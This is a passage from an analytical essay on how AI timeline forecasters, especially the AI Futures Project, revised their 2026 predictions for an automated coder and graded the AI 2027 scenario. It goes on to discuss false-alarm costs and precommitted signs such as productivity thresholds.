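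In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited METR's revised time horizons and results from new models. They now thought the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months, or a third of his revision.

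In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. If *u* is the present speed-up and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, AI reaches the twentyfold speed-up that Kokotajlo associated with an Automated Coder in

*d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)) months

He used a speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. But other defensible inputs give very different answers:

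| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

Kokotajlo was struck that this method, the time horizons and a projection of company revenue all gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. A footnote to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. Within three months, METR's report had changed their minds about the pace, so the agreement between the methods had been weak evidence.

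One rough test of whether a forecaster revises too often is to add up the squares of all her changes. If her revisions are sound, she can't predict the direction of the next one, and the total should average about *p*(1 − *p*) by the time she learns the answer, where *p* is her first estimate. For a first estimate of 40%, that is 0.24. Each move from 40% to 60% or back adds 0.04, so someone who makes more than about six such moves before learning anything definite is probably reacting to noise.

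All three of AI Futures' revisions in 2026 went in the same direction, which, if anything, suggests that it reacted too slowly. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about everyone who changed their dates because of METR. He thinks they should have made most of the change months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration all along, and he asks why anyone would be so sensitive to the exact points on a graph. Three revisions in one direction can also happen by chance, so they are weak evidence that AI Futures reacted too slowly.

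Medians make the revisions look larger than they are. In August, Lifland put a 10% chance on an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 50% chance on one by January 2030. That is 40 percentage points over 31 months, so shifting his median by a year changes the probability of one by a given date by only about 15 points. Kokotajlo's range for the same milestone, from January 2027 to April 2030, included every median he had given for it that year, so a reader who had planned for the whole range would have had little to change.

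### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* contains many predictions that people could check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the original scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so at the slower pace the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%.

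The predictions behind this average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the rate in the authors' main forecast, but at only 0.66 times the rate on their published graph, which contained an error.

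The scenario got a poor grade for research speed-ups because the AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. The group explained that a METR study had not yet come out when it wrote the scenario. It later estimated that AI's help reached the level assumed for early 2025 only at the end of that year.

Some political predictions failed outright. China was supposed to have merged its AI projects and made computing power a very high priority by mid-2026. The authors have not heard that it did, and they think they would have.

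*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, found that events were only about a month behind the scenario, but noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify. They mostly extend existing trends, so their accuracy is weak evidence for the scenario's frightening claims, which concern what happens once AI does the research.

Naam disputes even the trends. His figures show that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and broken tools. He calculates that *AI 2027* projected tasks more than a hundred times as long. Much of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR uses the time a skilled generalist needs, but an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth as long, so the same task counts as shorter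 when measured inside a company.

A fixed hundredfold gap would take about seven doublings to close, or 28 months if the length doubles every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and dates based on METR's tasks will be too early for work inside the companies.

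### Forecasts that came too early and too late

Other people's short-timeline claims have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In April 2024 Elon Musk expected AI smarter than the smartest human within two years. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In May 2026, eight months after that period ended, his own company, Anthropic, reported that AI was writing over 80% of its code.

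That same March, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. It is not yet clear whether the forecast will prove right. Mother Jones describes the best models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, but METR found that people still direct most of the research at Anthropic.

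Forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. If that doubled every four months, it would be close to 70 hours by December. Clark (2026) quotes her in *Import AI 448* as saying that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

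An older forecast of hers, from 2020, estimated when developers would be able to afford a training run large enough for transformative AI. According to a later assessment quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she was nearly right about spending and the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow by a factor of 3.7 at her rate and about 240 at the true one. She had based the 30% figure mainly on one paper about an image-recognition task.

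In one survey, forecasters predicted too much AI progress in 2025 on one measure and too little on another. They expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by half.

A list of failed predictions is misleading because forecasts with early dates fail first. Until transformative AI arrives, a forecast that it will arrive by a certain date can only fail or remain open, and a forecast of 2050 cannot fail before 2050. The list would therefore contain only short-timeline forecasts even if the people who made them were better forecasters than everyone else.

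Probabilities make the list even harder to interpret. If a forecaster correctly gives the event a 10% chance each year, the chance that it doesn't happen within five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Critics could then count five false alarms, though the forecaster made no mistake. The press also repeats a scenario's date more often than its probability, which is how an 80th-percentile scenario became known as a prediction for 2027.

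Selection also affects reported successes, because forecasters are more likely to announce successes than failures. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* reported a real success in April 2025, saying that OpenAI's newest models had matched the faster time-horizon curve the group had predicted only days before. Grading every prediction in a scenario, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did, avoids this selection problem.

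### The cost of a false alarm

People who announce crunch time when it has not come lose credibility, and those who believe them may make choices they regret, such as leaving a degree or spending their savings. More careful forecasters can lose credibility too, because the public rarely remembers who said what. This false-alarm objection applies even when forecasters are honest and competent. A group that warns whenever the chance reaches 10% will be wrong nine times out of ten, even with perfect estimates.

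The usual reply is that waiting for certainty means acting too late, since even Anthropic recognised an acceleration only afterwards. If the next doublings take months, a government that waits for an undisputed measurement will have very little time to act on it.

Which side is right depends on the circumstances. Suppose every false alarm drives away a fixed share of the remaining audience. One group warns when the chance of danger reaches 10%, and its warnings always come in time. Another waits until the chance reaches 50%, and is too late half the time. The table gives the average share of the original audience that hears a timely warning when the danger is real.

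| Audience lost with each false alarm | Warning at 10% | Waiting for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 48% |
| 10% | 53% | 45% |
| 20% | 36% | 42% |

Early warnings are better if each false alarm drives away less than about a seventh of the audience. Nobody has measured what share a false alarm about AI drives away. It probably depends on what people were asked to do, since they will more easily forgive being asked to support an inspection law than being asked to quit their jobs.

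A forecaster who gives an event a one-in-three chance of happening within the year is not refuted if it doesn't happen. Shlegeris stated a probability in this way. AI Futures was less careful in the full title of its November update, writing that it looks like the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all". The text of the update gives a probability of 35–65% for the more advanced milestone and assumes no slowdown. If the explosion doesn't happen in 2027, critics will quote the title.

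A warning that works may also look like a false alarm. If the companies slowed down in early 2027 because of forecasts like these, and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared, AI Futures' forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met. But nobody could show that it would have come true without the slowdown. Short-timeline claims will therefore tend to get less credit than they deserve if people act on them.

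### Signs fixed in advance

The kind of signs that Hadshar found missing would help with false alarms, because a forecaster who names a sign in advance can't later reinterpret events to fit her view.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute have since asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. People can use forecasts of this kind to work out how much a result should change their minds before they see it in a headline.

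In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that a real fourfold productivity gain would radically shorten its author's timelines. Anthropic's staff had already reported such a gain, but the author did not believe it. It was also unclear how much a gain of that size would speed up progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one staff had reported. By November, staff were reporting a gain three times as large as the earlier one, and METR thought the rate of progress had already roughly doubled.

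A useful sign therefore needs a measurement that both sides will accept, taken by someone outside the company, and a margin wide enough that ordinary error can't decide the result. Anthropic set its threshold of a doubled rate in advance. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the precautions tied to that threshold, including making the company's AI harder to steal. But the company judged for itself whether it had crossed the threshold, when the figure was too close to call. The policy would have been clearer with one set of precautions at 1.5 and another at 2.5, and with an outside group taking the measurement.

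The sign also has to remain usable as models improve, and the best models are already too capable for METR's time horizon to measure reliably. Forecasters may also change the threshold, as Kokotajlo did when he lowered his from three years to one. He explained why, but changing a threshold can shift the forecast date even when nothing in the world has changed. It would be better to report dates for both the old and new thresholds.

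Forecasts with vague probabilities are hard to judge afterwards. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, as saying there is "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. The deadline is clear, but "a reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%. If May 2027 passes without a disaster, readers won't be able to tell how much that counts against his forecast.

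People also need criteria for ending crunch time. A researcher might decide now to return to ordinary hours if an outside group finds at the end of 2027 that AI-driven acceleration at the leading companies is still below 2, and to give up her long-term projects if it is above 4. Between those values, she would change nothing. She might still be wrong, but she would not have to decide again after every new report, and her colleagues could tell her if she was ignoring her own rule.
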